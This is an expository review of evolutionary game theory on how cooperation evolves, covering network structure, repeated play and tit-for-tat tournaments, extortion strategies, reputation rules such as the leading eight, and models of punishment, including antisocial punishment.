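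Few biologists now fully accept or fully reject the equivalence of the two accounts. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies, of which 68 discussed equivalence. Twelve affirmed it without qualification and three rejected it. The other 53 accepted it only for certain cases, or accepted the mathematics but denied that both accounts explain equally well. One of the two authors classified all the studies, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the middle position seems right. Both accounts calculate the same evolutionary change, but neither alone identifies what caused it.

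### Cooperation on networks

Groups are a coarse description of who meets whom. Network models instead specify each individual's neighbours. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour and each neighbour gains b. In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours each individual has. The rule holds for weak selection in populations much larger than k. In simulations with 100 and 500 individuals, b/c had to be slightly higher than k, and the gap was smaller in the larger population.

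When a random individual dies, a cooperator and a defector next to the empty place may compete to fill it, with chances that depend on their payoffs. Offspring settle beside their parents, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. It gains b from that extra neighbour and loses c by helping each of its k neighbours, so it has the advantage if b > ck.

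This argument fails in the birth-death version, which reverses the order of events. An individual first reproduces, with a chance that depends on its payoff, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The competing cooperator and defector are now neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector receives help from the cooperator next to it. They therefore receive equal help, and the cooperator has the lower payoff because helping reduces its own.

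| How a place changes hands | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|
| A random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the place | b/c > k |
| A random individual keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour, depending on payoffs | b/c > k + 2 |
| A successful individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | never |

On a ring, where k is 2, a benefit three times the cost is therefore enough under the first rule but not the second.

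*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four rules on networks where everyone's ties have the same total strength. Cooperation can succeed when payoffs affect the second step, in which neighbours compete with each other, but never when they affect the first, in which the whole population competes. Cooperation fails there because, much as in Taylor's cancellation, a neighbour who receives help leaves more offspring, and these displace its own neighbours, including the helper.

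Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) call this sensitivity "especially troubling" in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, because real populations don't alternate births and deaths in a fixed order. The order would also matter for software, because users who give up an assistant and then copy a successful neighbour's choice roughly follow the death-birth rule, while a program that spreads by overwriting its neighbours follows the birth-death rule.

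### Networks of any shape

In real networks, individuals rarely all have the same number of neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) derives an exact threshold for any network under weak selection, including networks whose ties differ in strength. The method traces the ancestry of two individuals back through the network until their lines meet. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times this takes for individuals at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. The longer the time, the more of the process the two individuals spend as different types.

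Under the death-birth rule, a cooperator competes for empty places with individuals two steps away. Compared with such a rival, it pays the cost for an additional time t₂ and receives help for an additional time t₃ − t₁. Selection therefore favours cooperation when b(t₃ − t₁) > c·t₂, or, if t₃ is greater than t₁,

b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

When all N individuals have k neighbours, the threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which approaches k as the population grows. For 100 individuals with four neighbours each, it is 4.26.

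Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. If everyone in a large population has five equally strong ties, b/c has to exceed 5 for cooperation to succeed. If one of each person's five ties is ten times as strong as the others, the threshold drops to about 1.9. Cooperation can't succeed on a star network, where one hub connects to everyone else, because t₃ and t₁ are equal. Joining two large stars at their hubs makes cooperation possible, with a threshold of 2.5.

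Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million computer-generated networks of 100 to 150 individuals. Cooperation was possible in 71% of them, but always required a benefit-to-cost ratio above the average number of neighbours. In most of the rest, selection could favour spite, meaning paying a cost to harm others. A network of wild zebras behaved like a well-mixed population if every recorded association counted equally, but could support cooperation if preferred associations counted for more. Predictions for real populations therefore depend on what the researcher counts as a tie.

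Even when these thresholds are met, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over may be barely above 1/N under weak selection. In simulations, the formula remained accurate when helping reduced fitness by up to 2.5%. For strong selection, there is probably no efficient method that works on every network. Experimenters have since tested the effect of network structure on people, who may not copy each other according to any of these rules.

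### When players can cut ties

The models so far keep the network fixed. If players can leave partners who defect, ties between cooperators last longer than ties with defectors, so cooperators receive more of the available help. In 2006 Jorge Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak showed that when ties change much faster than strategies, the result is equivalent to a well-mixed population playing a different game, in which each payoff is multiplied by the fraction of time that the tie exists.

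Suppose a tie between two cooperators exists 90% of the time, and a tie between a cooperator and a defector 30% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.3 × −1 = −0.3 |
| A defector earns | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0 |

The donation game has become a stag hunt. Cooperators do better than defectors when they make up more than a quarter of the population, and worse when they make up less. Cutting ties therefore lets established cooperators resist defectors, but it doesn't let a few cooperators invade a population of defectors, because they have almost nobody worth staying with. For cooperation to be stable at these values of b and c, ties between cooperators must exist more than 1.5 times as much of the time as ties between cooperators and defectors. This is harder if defectors find new partners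 quickly or if defection is hard to detect. If partners are slow to leave, a defector can also earn enough for others to copy it before the ties break.

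## Theory of repeated interaction and reputation

Even when individuals cannot choose their partners, if the same two keep meeting, each can make its help depend on what the other did before, so a defector loses future help. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed this explanation of cooperation, now called direct reciprocity, in 1971. It does not require the individuals to be related, so it could apply to strangers and even to members of different species.

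### When reciprocity pays

Suppose that after each round of the donation game the same two players meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. The average game then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A constant defector gets b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat therefore resists defectors when

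(b − c)/(1 − w) > b,

which simplifies to

w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, w has to exceed 1/3. If w is 0.9, the average game lasts ten rounds and the total payoffs are:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A tit-for-tat player earns | 20 | −1 |
| A constant defector earns | 3 | 0 |

This is another stag hunt. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, these players average 20x − (1 − x) and defectors average 3x. Tit-for-tat therefore does better only when x is above 1/18. Below that share, tit-for-tat players meet too many defectors to make up for their first-round losses.

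Tit-for-tat needs only slight assortment to get started. If rare tit-for-tat players meet each other with probability r, they average 20r − (1 − r), while the defectors around them earn almost nothing. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads when r is above 1/21, or just under 5%, whereas unconditional cooperation needs r above 1/3. Chance can also help tit-for-tat take over. In a large finite population of size N under weak selection, a strategy has a better than 1/N chance of fixation if its break-even frequency is below one third, and tit-for-tat's is well below that here.

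Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the players do not know which round is the last. If they knew, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round. Defection in the round before would then go unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even when the end is uncertain, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, and if w, the probability of another round, is high enough, there are equilibria at every level of cooperation between constant defection and full cooperation.

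### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for good strategies by holding tournaments between computer programs. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the first, which had 14 entries, mostly from experts in game theory, plus a program that moved at random. Each pair played 200 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got 0. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per game, compared with the 600 that constant mutual cooperation would have given. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first.

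*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that tit-for-tat won again in a second tournament, where the 62 entrants could study the first results and nobody knew how long a game would last.

In 1981, Axelrod and Hamilton used the scores from the second tournament to calculate how the shares of the strategies would change over generations, and tit-for-tat again did best. They also proved that if w is high enough, no single mutant in a population of tit-for-tat players can do better than they do. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) gives the two thresholds for w, one at which a mutant gains nothing by always defecting and one at which it gains nothing by alternating between defection and cooperation. With the tournament's payoffs these are 1/2 and 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3. In the donation game both equal c/b.

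Tit-for-tat's first victory depended on the tournament's format, though many readers concluded that tit-for-tat was simply a good way to behave. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) showed this in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five and sending each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11% of the tournaments and another nice program won 30%. They also point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner, so it would have come last if Axelrod had counted games won. This objection matters less for evolution, because a strategy spreads according to its own total payoff, not how many partners it beats.

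Tit-for-tat's success also depended on its opponents. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, used the surviving code to repeat the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative, which checks every 25 moves whether its partner seems random or hostile, won 31%. When the researchers added every strategy from a modern collection of more than 250, the best original entry came 16th, behind strategies that had mostly been trained by reinforcement learning (Knight, 2025, *A new preprint*). Tit-for-tat still usually won when they added only a few newcomers to the original field, which suggests that the original opponents suited it unusually well. It also lost a 2004 rerun to a team of programs that could recognize each other.

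In an evolving population, the opponents change as some strategies spread and others disappear, so winning against a fixed set of opponents is weak evidence that a strategy will survive in the long run.

### Why no strategy is safe

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that every strategy without an element of chance can be invaded. Their example starts with a population of tit-for-tat players and a few who play tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The two types always cooperate with each other, so neither has an advantage. Mutation then keeps adding a few suspicious players, who play tit-for-tat but defect in the first round.

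With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 8.9 on average against a suspicious tit-for-tat player, because the two take turns retaliating. A tit-for-two-tats player earns 17 against the same opponent, because it ignores the first defection and both cooperate from the second round on. Tit-for-two-tats therefore replaces tit-for-tat. But a player who defects in every other round earns 25.3 against tit-for-two-tats, more than the 20 that tit-for-two-tats players earn with each other.

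The same problem affects any pure strategy. Two strategies that behave identically towards each other can still differ in how they would react to moves that neither makes. If a rare third strategy makes those moves, it determines which of the two does better. By the threshold Brembs gives, the theorem applies in the donation game whenever w exceeds c/b, which is exactly when tit-for-tat resists defectors.

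Mistakes can remove this particular problem because they make every sequence of moves happen sometimes. A follow-up paper, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, shows that a pure strategy can then be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence.

Defection can return even more simply when players make no mistakes. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators earn 20, the same as tit-for-tat players do, so their share can grow by chance. A defector earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator but only 3 from a tit-for-tat player, and can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed about 63% of the population. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) adds that tit-for-tat players may have a lower payoff because they must keep track of their partner's last move. Selection then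 favours unconditional cooperators, so their share can grow without relying on chance.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the term "indirect invasion" for cases where a harmless mutant spreads by chance and lets in another that could not have invaded alone. They simulated strategies as finite automata, which are machines that move between internal states depending on what the partner does. Mutations could add or delete states and change what the machine did in each, and a machine could grow to any size. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves from one equilibrium to another in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

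Populations of defectors can also be invaded. Suspicious tit-for-tat players can spread among them by chance, because everyone in the mixed population defects. A strategy that opens with two cooperative moves can then invade, since its first move gets suspicious partners to cooperate. Populations therefore cycle between cooperation and defection. Because the theory covers every deterministic strategy, García and van Veelen conclude that smarter players would not escape the cycles. The average level of cooperation depends more on which mutants tend to appear.

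That dependence may explain why *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* reaches a more optimistic result. Mutations in its model favour strategies with all-or-nothing responses, such as always cooperating after mutual cooperation. Cooperation is generally stable there, and mutation makes it harder for harmless mutants to undermine cooperation.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

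Tit-for-tat does poorly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until someone makes another mistake. With b = 3 and c = 1, this halves their average payoff from 2 to 1 per round, and the next mistake may leave both defecting. In a very long game, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time, however rare mistakes are.

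Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and forgives a defection with some probability f. Forgiveness ends the feuds, but too much of it invites exploitation. Someone who defects against a generous player saves c now and lowers the chance of receiving b in the next round from 1 to f. Defection therefore doesn't pay as long as w·b(1 − f) > c, or

f < 1 − c/(w·b).

At w = 0.9, the limit on forgiveness is 63% of defections. This equals the earlier threshold for the share of unconditional cooperators, because defectors gain as much when every player forgives 63% of defections as when 63% of players forgive all of them.

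In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated how such strategies replace one another, starting with 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat. As Brembs describes it, players that almost always defected spread first by exploiting the most forgiving players. Once few forgiving players were left, the defectors mostly met each other, and the tit-for-tat players, who could still cooperate among themselves, took over. Generous tit-for-tat then replaced them because mistakes reduced its payoff less.

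The following year Nowak and Sigmund, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift...* (1993), let strategies respond to their own last move as well. More than 80% of their 40 simulations ended with a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov), which repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. When one of two such players defects by accident, the other switches to defection while the first keeps defecting. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperation.

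Win-stay, lose-shift also stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by chance. After one accidental defection against such a player, it goes on defecting because defecting pays. Its weakness is that it tries to cooperate with a constant defector in every other round. This makes it much harder to establish than tit-for-tat, as the total payoffs at w = 0.9 show, leaving out mistakes:

| Strategy | Earns with its own type | Earns against a defector | Defector earns against it | Share it needs to outdo defectors |
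|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | −10 | 30 | never enough |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 | 3 | 1/18 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (f = 1/3) | 20 | −4 | 12 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 20 | −5.3 | 15.8 | 5/9 |

Tit-for-tat is therefore good at starting cooperation among defectors, while the other two are better at maintaining it when players make mistakes. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* notes that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if b/c is high enough and mistakes are rare, but only if both players move at the same time. When they take turns, strategies that remember one round can sustain cooperation only by sometimes acting at random, and none is evolutionarily stable.

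### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who remembers only the previous round can set the relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes this relationship as linear. One version of this strategy lets a player extort its partner.

The donation game allows a simple example. Suppose an extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after the partner has cooperated, and never after the partner has defected. Over many rounds, the extortioner then cooperates 5/7 as often as the partner does, no matter what pattern the partner follows. If the partner cooperates in a share y of the rounds, their average payoffs per round with b = 3 and c = 1 are:

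- extortioner: 3y − (5/7)y = (16/7)y
- partner: 3 × (5/7)y − y = (8/7)y

The extortioner always earns twice as much as its partner. But the partner also earns more the more often it cooperates, so its best response is to cooperate every time, which earns it 1.14 and the extortioner 2.29. If the extortioner returned cooperation with probability 1 instead of 5/7, it would be playing tit-for-tat and the two payoffs would be equal.

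Extortion works against a partner who adapts, but it does poorly when strategies spread by copying. When two extortioners play each other, each cooperates only 5/7 as often as the other, so cooperation falls to zero and both earn nothing.

The generous counterpart reverses the rule. It always cooperates after cooperation and defects with probability 5/7 after defection, so it *defects* 5/7 as often as its partner. Whenever the two fall short of the 2 points that mutual cooperation pays, the generous player bears twice as much of the loss. Generous tit-for-tat is a strategy of this kind, here with f = 2/7. The long-run payoffs per round are:

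| | Partner extorts | Partner is generous |
|---|---|---|
| An extortioner earns | 0 | 1.33 |
| A generous player earns | 0.67 | 2 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner earns 1.33 and the generous player earns 0.67. But against either type of partner, a generous player earns 0.67 more than an extortioner would, so generosity spreads in a large population whatever its starting share. In a population of two, the extortioner earns more. In a population of three, both types earn the same, and in a population of four or more, the generous players earn more.

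In 2013, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found the same pattern across a much wider range of strategies, with generous ones winning in all but very small populations. Generous strategies don't end the cycles that García and van Veelen describe, because when players make no mistakes, unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among generous players too.

Larger groups make reciprocity harder, since a player who stops contributing to a shared pot hurts the other cooperators along with the defector. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) analysed repeated public goods games with any number of players and found that longer memories give players more ways to stabilize cooperation, especially in small groups.

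### Defectors who move on

Direct reciprocity also assumes that a defector has to face the partner it exploited. A mobile defector can take the benefit once and leave. In a 1993 model by Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar, which Brembs reviews, the outcome depends on how long partnerships last and how long it takes to find a new partner. Measuring both in rounds, and calling the search time s, cooperation in the donation game resists mobile defectors only if the average partnership lasts longer than

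s·b/(s(b − c) − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, if finding a new partner takes one round, partnerships must last more than three rounds for cooperators to do better than defectors. If the search takes half a round or less, no length is enough. Software agents that can change partners almost instantly might be in this range.

Information from third parties can reduce the benefit of leaving. In 1992 Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin studied an "observer" version of tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by defecting if it has seen its new partner defect against someone else. This version outperformed ordinary tit-for-tat only when w was fairly low and defectors were common. When partners meet often enough, players can punish defectors themselves and gain little from watching others.

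### Reputation

Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, so cooperation can last even if no two individuals ever meet twice. Suppose players know a partner's record with probability q, and "discriminators" help everyone except known defectors. Among discriminators each player earns b − c per round. A defector among them receives help only from those who don't know its record, and earns b(1 − q). Discriminators therefore resist defectors when

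q > c/b.

This is the condition for direct reciprocity with q in place of w. The formula for the share of the population that discriminators need in order to spread is also the same, so at q = 0.9 they again need 1/18.

The condition applies only if a record shows who is a defector, which is hard to achieve because discriminators also refuse to help. If the record shows only whether someone helped in the last round, a discriminator who refuses a known defector saves 1 but then looks like a defector. It can expect to lose 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in the next round if most others discriminate, so it would do better to help everyone. But if all discriminators did this, nobody would refuse defectors, and defectors could invade. A useful record must therefore distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

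In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for rules that do this. In their model everyone's standing is either good or bad. A rule for judging someone's behaviour can take account of what they did, their previous standing and the recipient's standing, which allows 256 rules. There are 16 ways of deciding whom to help on the basis of the two players' standings, so there are 4,096 combinations. Eight of these, now known as the "leading eight", kept cooperation high and resisted invasion. They agree on most judgements:

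| The donor was | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good | bad | either | good |
| Bad | good | bad | either | either |

The three open cases, with two possible judgements each, produce the eight rules. Under all eight, a good person can refuse to help a bad one without losing good standing, and a bad person can regain good standing by helping someone good.

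### When people disagree about who is good

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone has the same opinion of each person. If people judge privately and sometimes make mistakes, a single disagreement can spread. Suppose Ann wrongly thinks Carl is bad and refuses to help him. Bob, who knows that Carl is good, sees the refusal as unjustified and now thinks Ann is bad. Others who share Ann's mistake still approve of her, so people now disagree about Ann as well as Carl.

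Under "stern judging", one of the eight rules, observers approve of helping good people and refusing to help bad ones, and condemn everything else. An observer therefore approves of a donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient, so two observers agree about the donor exactly when they already agreed about the recipient. Nothing in this process restores agreement, and each mistake reduces it, so in the long run two people's opinions of a third match only half the time, as they would by chance.

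At that point discriminators help half the time, and they help defectors as often as they help each other. With b = 3 and c = 1, a population of discriminators earns an average of 1 per round, while a defector among them earns 1.5. This happens even if everyone observes every action, so a high q does not prevent it. Other rules in the leading eight are less fragile, but Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that most of them are no longer stable when judgements are private and subject to error.

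A shared public record would keep opinions aligned, provided someone maintains it accurately. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) examines a simpler record, which counts a person's defections without considering whether they were justified. Two people cooperate until either one's record reaches a set number of defections, so a person can make some mistakes and some justified refusals without losing others' cooperation.

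Such populations can resist a small invasion by constant defectors, but only in some dilemmas. Let g be what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and l what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, both as multiples of the payoff from mutual cooperation. The result requires g < l/(1 + l), so defecting must gain a player more against a defector than against a cooperator. In the donation game, defecting saves c against either opponent, so g equals l and the condition always fails.

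## Theory of punishment

*Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) notes that models of repeated play predict little cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless the members are very closely related. Unlike withholding one's own contribution, punishment can target the defector alone, but it reduces the payoff of whoever provides it.

The usual model adds a second stage to the public goods game. Punishers pay 1 into the shared pot, and then also pay to fine each defector in their group. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, use groups of five, a pot that triples in value, and a fine of 1 that costs the punisher 0.3. A contributor gets back 0.6 of each unit paid in, so defecting saves 0.4. The payoffs are:

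| | Other four are punishers | Other four are defectors |
|---|---|---|
| A punisher earns | 2 | −1.6 |
| A defector earns | −1.6 | 0 |

A defector among four punishers takes 2.4 from the pot but loses 4 in fines. A lone punisher among four defectors loses 0.4 by contributing and another 1.2 by fining all four. In a group of n players, punishers resist defectors when

(n − 1) × fine > saving from defecting.

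This is another stag hunt. In a large well-mixed population of these two types, punishers do better only if they make up more than about 31% of it.

### The second-order free rider

The population may also include plain cooperators, who contribute but never fine anyone. They are second-order free riders, because they benefit from the order that punishers maintain but spend nothing on fines. If nobody ever defects, both types earn 2 and the share of plain cooperators can grow by chance. If players defect by mistake 5% of the time, a punisher spends an average of 0.06 per round on fines, so plain cooperators have a small but steady advantage.

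In a population of punishers and plain cooperators, a rare defector does better than the rest only once punishers fall below 10%. But nothing stops their share from falling that far, and once defectors spread, fining them leaves punishers further behind plain cooperators. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), for example, lets the pot's growth factor depend on the mix of players and looks for versions of the game that would protect punishers.

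### Proposed solutions

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) extends punishment to those who fail to punish. In the five-player example, a plain cooperator who doesn't punish a defector saves 0.3, but each of the other three members then fines it 1. A rule of punishing anyone who breaks the rule, including by not punishing, is stable once it is common. Henrich and Boyd accept the logic but doubt that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) points out another weakness. While everyone contributes, nobody can tell who would have punished a defector, so plain cooperators can still increase by chance.

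Henrich and Boyd's own solution relies on people's tendency to copy the majority. If a share p of the population has some trait, such as punishing defectors, the share changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(1 − α) × payoff gap + α(2p − 1)].

The payoff gap is how much more people with the trait earn than people without it, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the weight people give to conformity. Conformity could sustain unpunished cooperation only if α exceeded 0.5, and then no new practice could spread, however useful. Punishment is easier to sustain because punishers rarely have to act once most people contribute. With a 5% error rate and the fine and cost above, an α of about 0.015 is enough to sustain it.

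Punishing non-punishers lowers a player's payoff even less, because it is needed only when one player mistakenly defects and another mistakenly fails to punish them. The payoff disadvantage of punishing keeps shrinking at each higher order of punishment, so even very weak conformity eventually outweighs it. The fines at that order then make it profitable to punish at the order below, and so on down until contributing is profitable too. But conformity stabilizes whatever behavior is common, so it would also stabilize defection in a population of defectors.

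In 2003 Boyd and colleagues made a similar argument about selection between groups. Punishers in an orderly group are only 0.06 worse off in the example than cooperators who don't punish, whereas unpunished defectors gain 0.4 by not contributing. A modest advantage for groups with many punishers can therefore offset punishers' losses within their groups. This mechanism also works best once punishers are common.

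Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model how punishment could start in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. Punishers first give up some payoff to signal that they are willing to punish, and they act only if enough others signal too. When punishers are rare, they therefore lose only the payoff they gave up to signal. Each punisher also loses less as more join in, and so does the group as a whole. If a lone punisher loses 1.5 by punishing a defector, four acting together lose about 0.09 each, or 0.375 in total.

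Plain cooperators can't completely replace these punishers, because in a group with exactly as many punishers as it needs, anyone who stopped punishing would end cooperation for the whole group, including themselves. Selection therefore maintains a mixture in which some punish and the rest contribute to avoid punishment. In groups of 18 where at least four must act together, cooperation yields about two-thirds of the gains that stricter thresholds would allow.

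If groups form at random, coordinated punishers still can't invade a population that never punishes. They can invade if relatedness within groups is 0.07, a rough estimate for human foragers, and the group as a whole gains four times what a contributor gives up. With the same fourfold gain, unconditional contributors would need a relatedness of about 0.21. If the gain is only twofold, a relatedness of 0.07 is not enough for the punishers.

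In Hauert and colleagues' model, punishment can become established without any relatedness because players can stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1. A group of defectors earns nothing, so these "loners" replace them. Once most players stay out, the few who take part are in small groups, where contributors get back more than they put in. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 1.5 for each unit contributed. Cooperators therefore replace loners. Without punishers, defectors would then replace cooperators and the cycle would start again. But while defectors are scarce, punishers lose almost nothing by punishing, so they can take over by chance, and defectors can't easily displace them.

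When participation is optional, a population of 100 players with rare mutations consists of punishers about 72% of the time. If everyone has to take part, it consists of defectors almost all the time. If punishers also punish loners, the players who stay out, the 72% falls to 40% because punishment becomes harder to establish. Optional participation only works as a solution if people can do without the shared good and are better off staying out than they would be if everyone defected. It therefore can't explain cooperation on shared goods such as a stable climate, which nobody can opt out of.

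Sigmund and colleagues compare fines that individuals impose with a prepaid system, in which "pool-punishers" pay into an enforcement fund before the game, much as people pay for a police force. Those who don't pay are visible even when nobody defects, so the system can fine them too. When it fines both groups, pool-punishers take over almost completely, even in competition with individual punishers. When it fines only defectors, individual punishers make up about 95% of a population of 100 in the long run.

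The prepaid system is stable, but at the paper's settings it lowers a player's payoff in a fully cooperative group from 2 to 1.3. Both kinds of punishment also require players to be able to opt out of the game, since defectors take over if it is compulsory. Other designs might avoid that requirement. In the model from *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021), punishment financed from a shared pool evolves without any other mechanism that favours cooperation.

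Punishing can benefit the punisher if it consists of refusing to help. In Panchanathan and Boyd's *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), players choose once whether to contribute to a group project and then repeatedly have the chance to help a neighbour in need. "Shunners" contribute, and refuse to help anyone who didn't. Others regard the refusal as justified, so shunners keep both their good reputation and what they would have given. Cooperators who help everybody earn less. Mistakes make shunning more stable, because each one gives shunners another chance to withhold help without harming their reputation.

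In a large group where nobody makes mistakes, shunners resist defectors if the net gain from mutual help over the whole relationship exceeds the cost of contributing. For example, if help is worth 2 and costs 1, and the group meets for 20 rounds on average, the net gain is 20, so shunners resist defectors when contributing costs 5.

Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who contribute to the project but accept help without giving any. He showed that cooperation breaks down in a simplified version once such people appear. The objection looks weaker against the original model, where anyone who refuses to help a deserving neighbour loses their good standing and therefore the shunners' help. A more serious limitation, shared by other models of reputation, is that everyone must know and agree on everyone's record.

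Shunners also have trouble spreading when they are rare and the people around them help each other regardless of who contributes to the project. A shunner refuses to help these neighbours, who consider the refusal unjustified and stop helping the shunner. The longer the group stays together, the more help the shunner loses.

### What enforcement requires

Penalties deter defection only if they fall on defectors more often than on contributors. With four punishers in the example, contributing is worthwhile if each of them is at least 10 percentage points more likely to fine a defector than a contributor. With one punisher, the difference must be at least 40 points. A defector who can leave before being fined, or return under a new name, may eliminate that difference. This could be a problem with software agents whose operators can easily open new accounts.

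The solutions differ in what others must be able to observe and in how they keep enforcement affordable:

| Solution | What others must observe | Why enforcement is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing non-punishers | Who defected and who let it pass | Offences are rare once most people comply |
| Conformity or group selection | Who defected | Offences are rare, and copying the majority or success between groups covers the remaining loss |
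| Coordinated punishment | Who defected and who is willing to punish | Punishers share the cost and never act alone |
| Option to stay out | Who took part and defected | Punishers spread while defectors are scarce |
| Prepaid enforcement | Who paid into the fund | Everyone pays a fixed share |
| Withholding help | Everyone's record | Refusing to help saves money |

### Punishment can stabilize anything

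Boyd and Richerson's title includes "anything else" because their argument for stability doesn't depend on what the punishers demand. Suppose the rule in the five-player game requires everyone to destroy 1 unit of their own payoff. Someone who complies loses 1, and someone who refuses loses 4 in fines, so compliance is stable even though everyone would be better off without the rule. Panchanathan and Boyd's condition for shunning also doesn't include the project's value, so shunners can sustain a project that returns less than people put into it.

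*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment can maintain. Members of a cartel could likewise punish anyone who lowers prices, cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. Punishment can therefore explain why a norm lasts, but not why it is useful. The usual explanation for useful norms is competition between groups, in which groups with beneficial norms grow, attract migrants or are imitated by other groups. Without such competition, there is little reason to expect punishment to favour cooperation over some other rule.

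### When defectors can punish too

Most of these models allow only contributors to punish. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed this restriction from the game with an option to stay out. Each player cooperates, defects or stays out, and separately decides whether to punish each of the three types, which gives 24 strategies. They calculated the long-run results for 100,000 random combinations of payoffs:

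| Who can punish | Average level of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% |
| Only cooperators, and only defectors as targets | 87% |
| Anyone, with anyone as a target | 34% |

The gain from punishment disappears because all three types can use it to protect themselves. Cooperators would normally replace loners, but they can't replace loners who punish cooperators. Likewise, loners can't replace defectors who punish loners. Players punish cooperators about as often as they punish defectors, and punishment lowers everyone's payoff without increasing cooperation. No type can stop punishing without becoming open to invasion again.

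Stronger fines don't solve this, since they protect every type equally well. Cooperation exceeded 65% only where contributions were highly productive and fines were very weak, averaging 0.11 compared with 7.45 across all the combinations. If staying out is impossible, selection never favours cooperation over defection, and defectors who punish cooperators are the most common type. Some people also punish contributors in laboratory games, so there is an empirical reason to allow for it in models.

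Whether punishment supports cooperation depends largely on who can punish. In 2012 Julián García and Arne Traulsen found that selection favours cooperation again if loners can't punish cooperators, even if defectors still can. Coordinating punishment is a less reliable safeguard, because defectors can coordinate too. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (2019), García and Traulsen found that coordinated punishment can emerge when every strategy is available, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits its stability.

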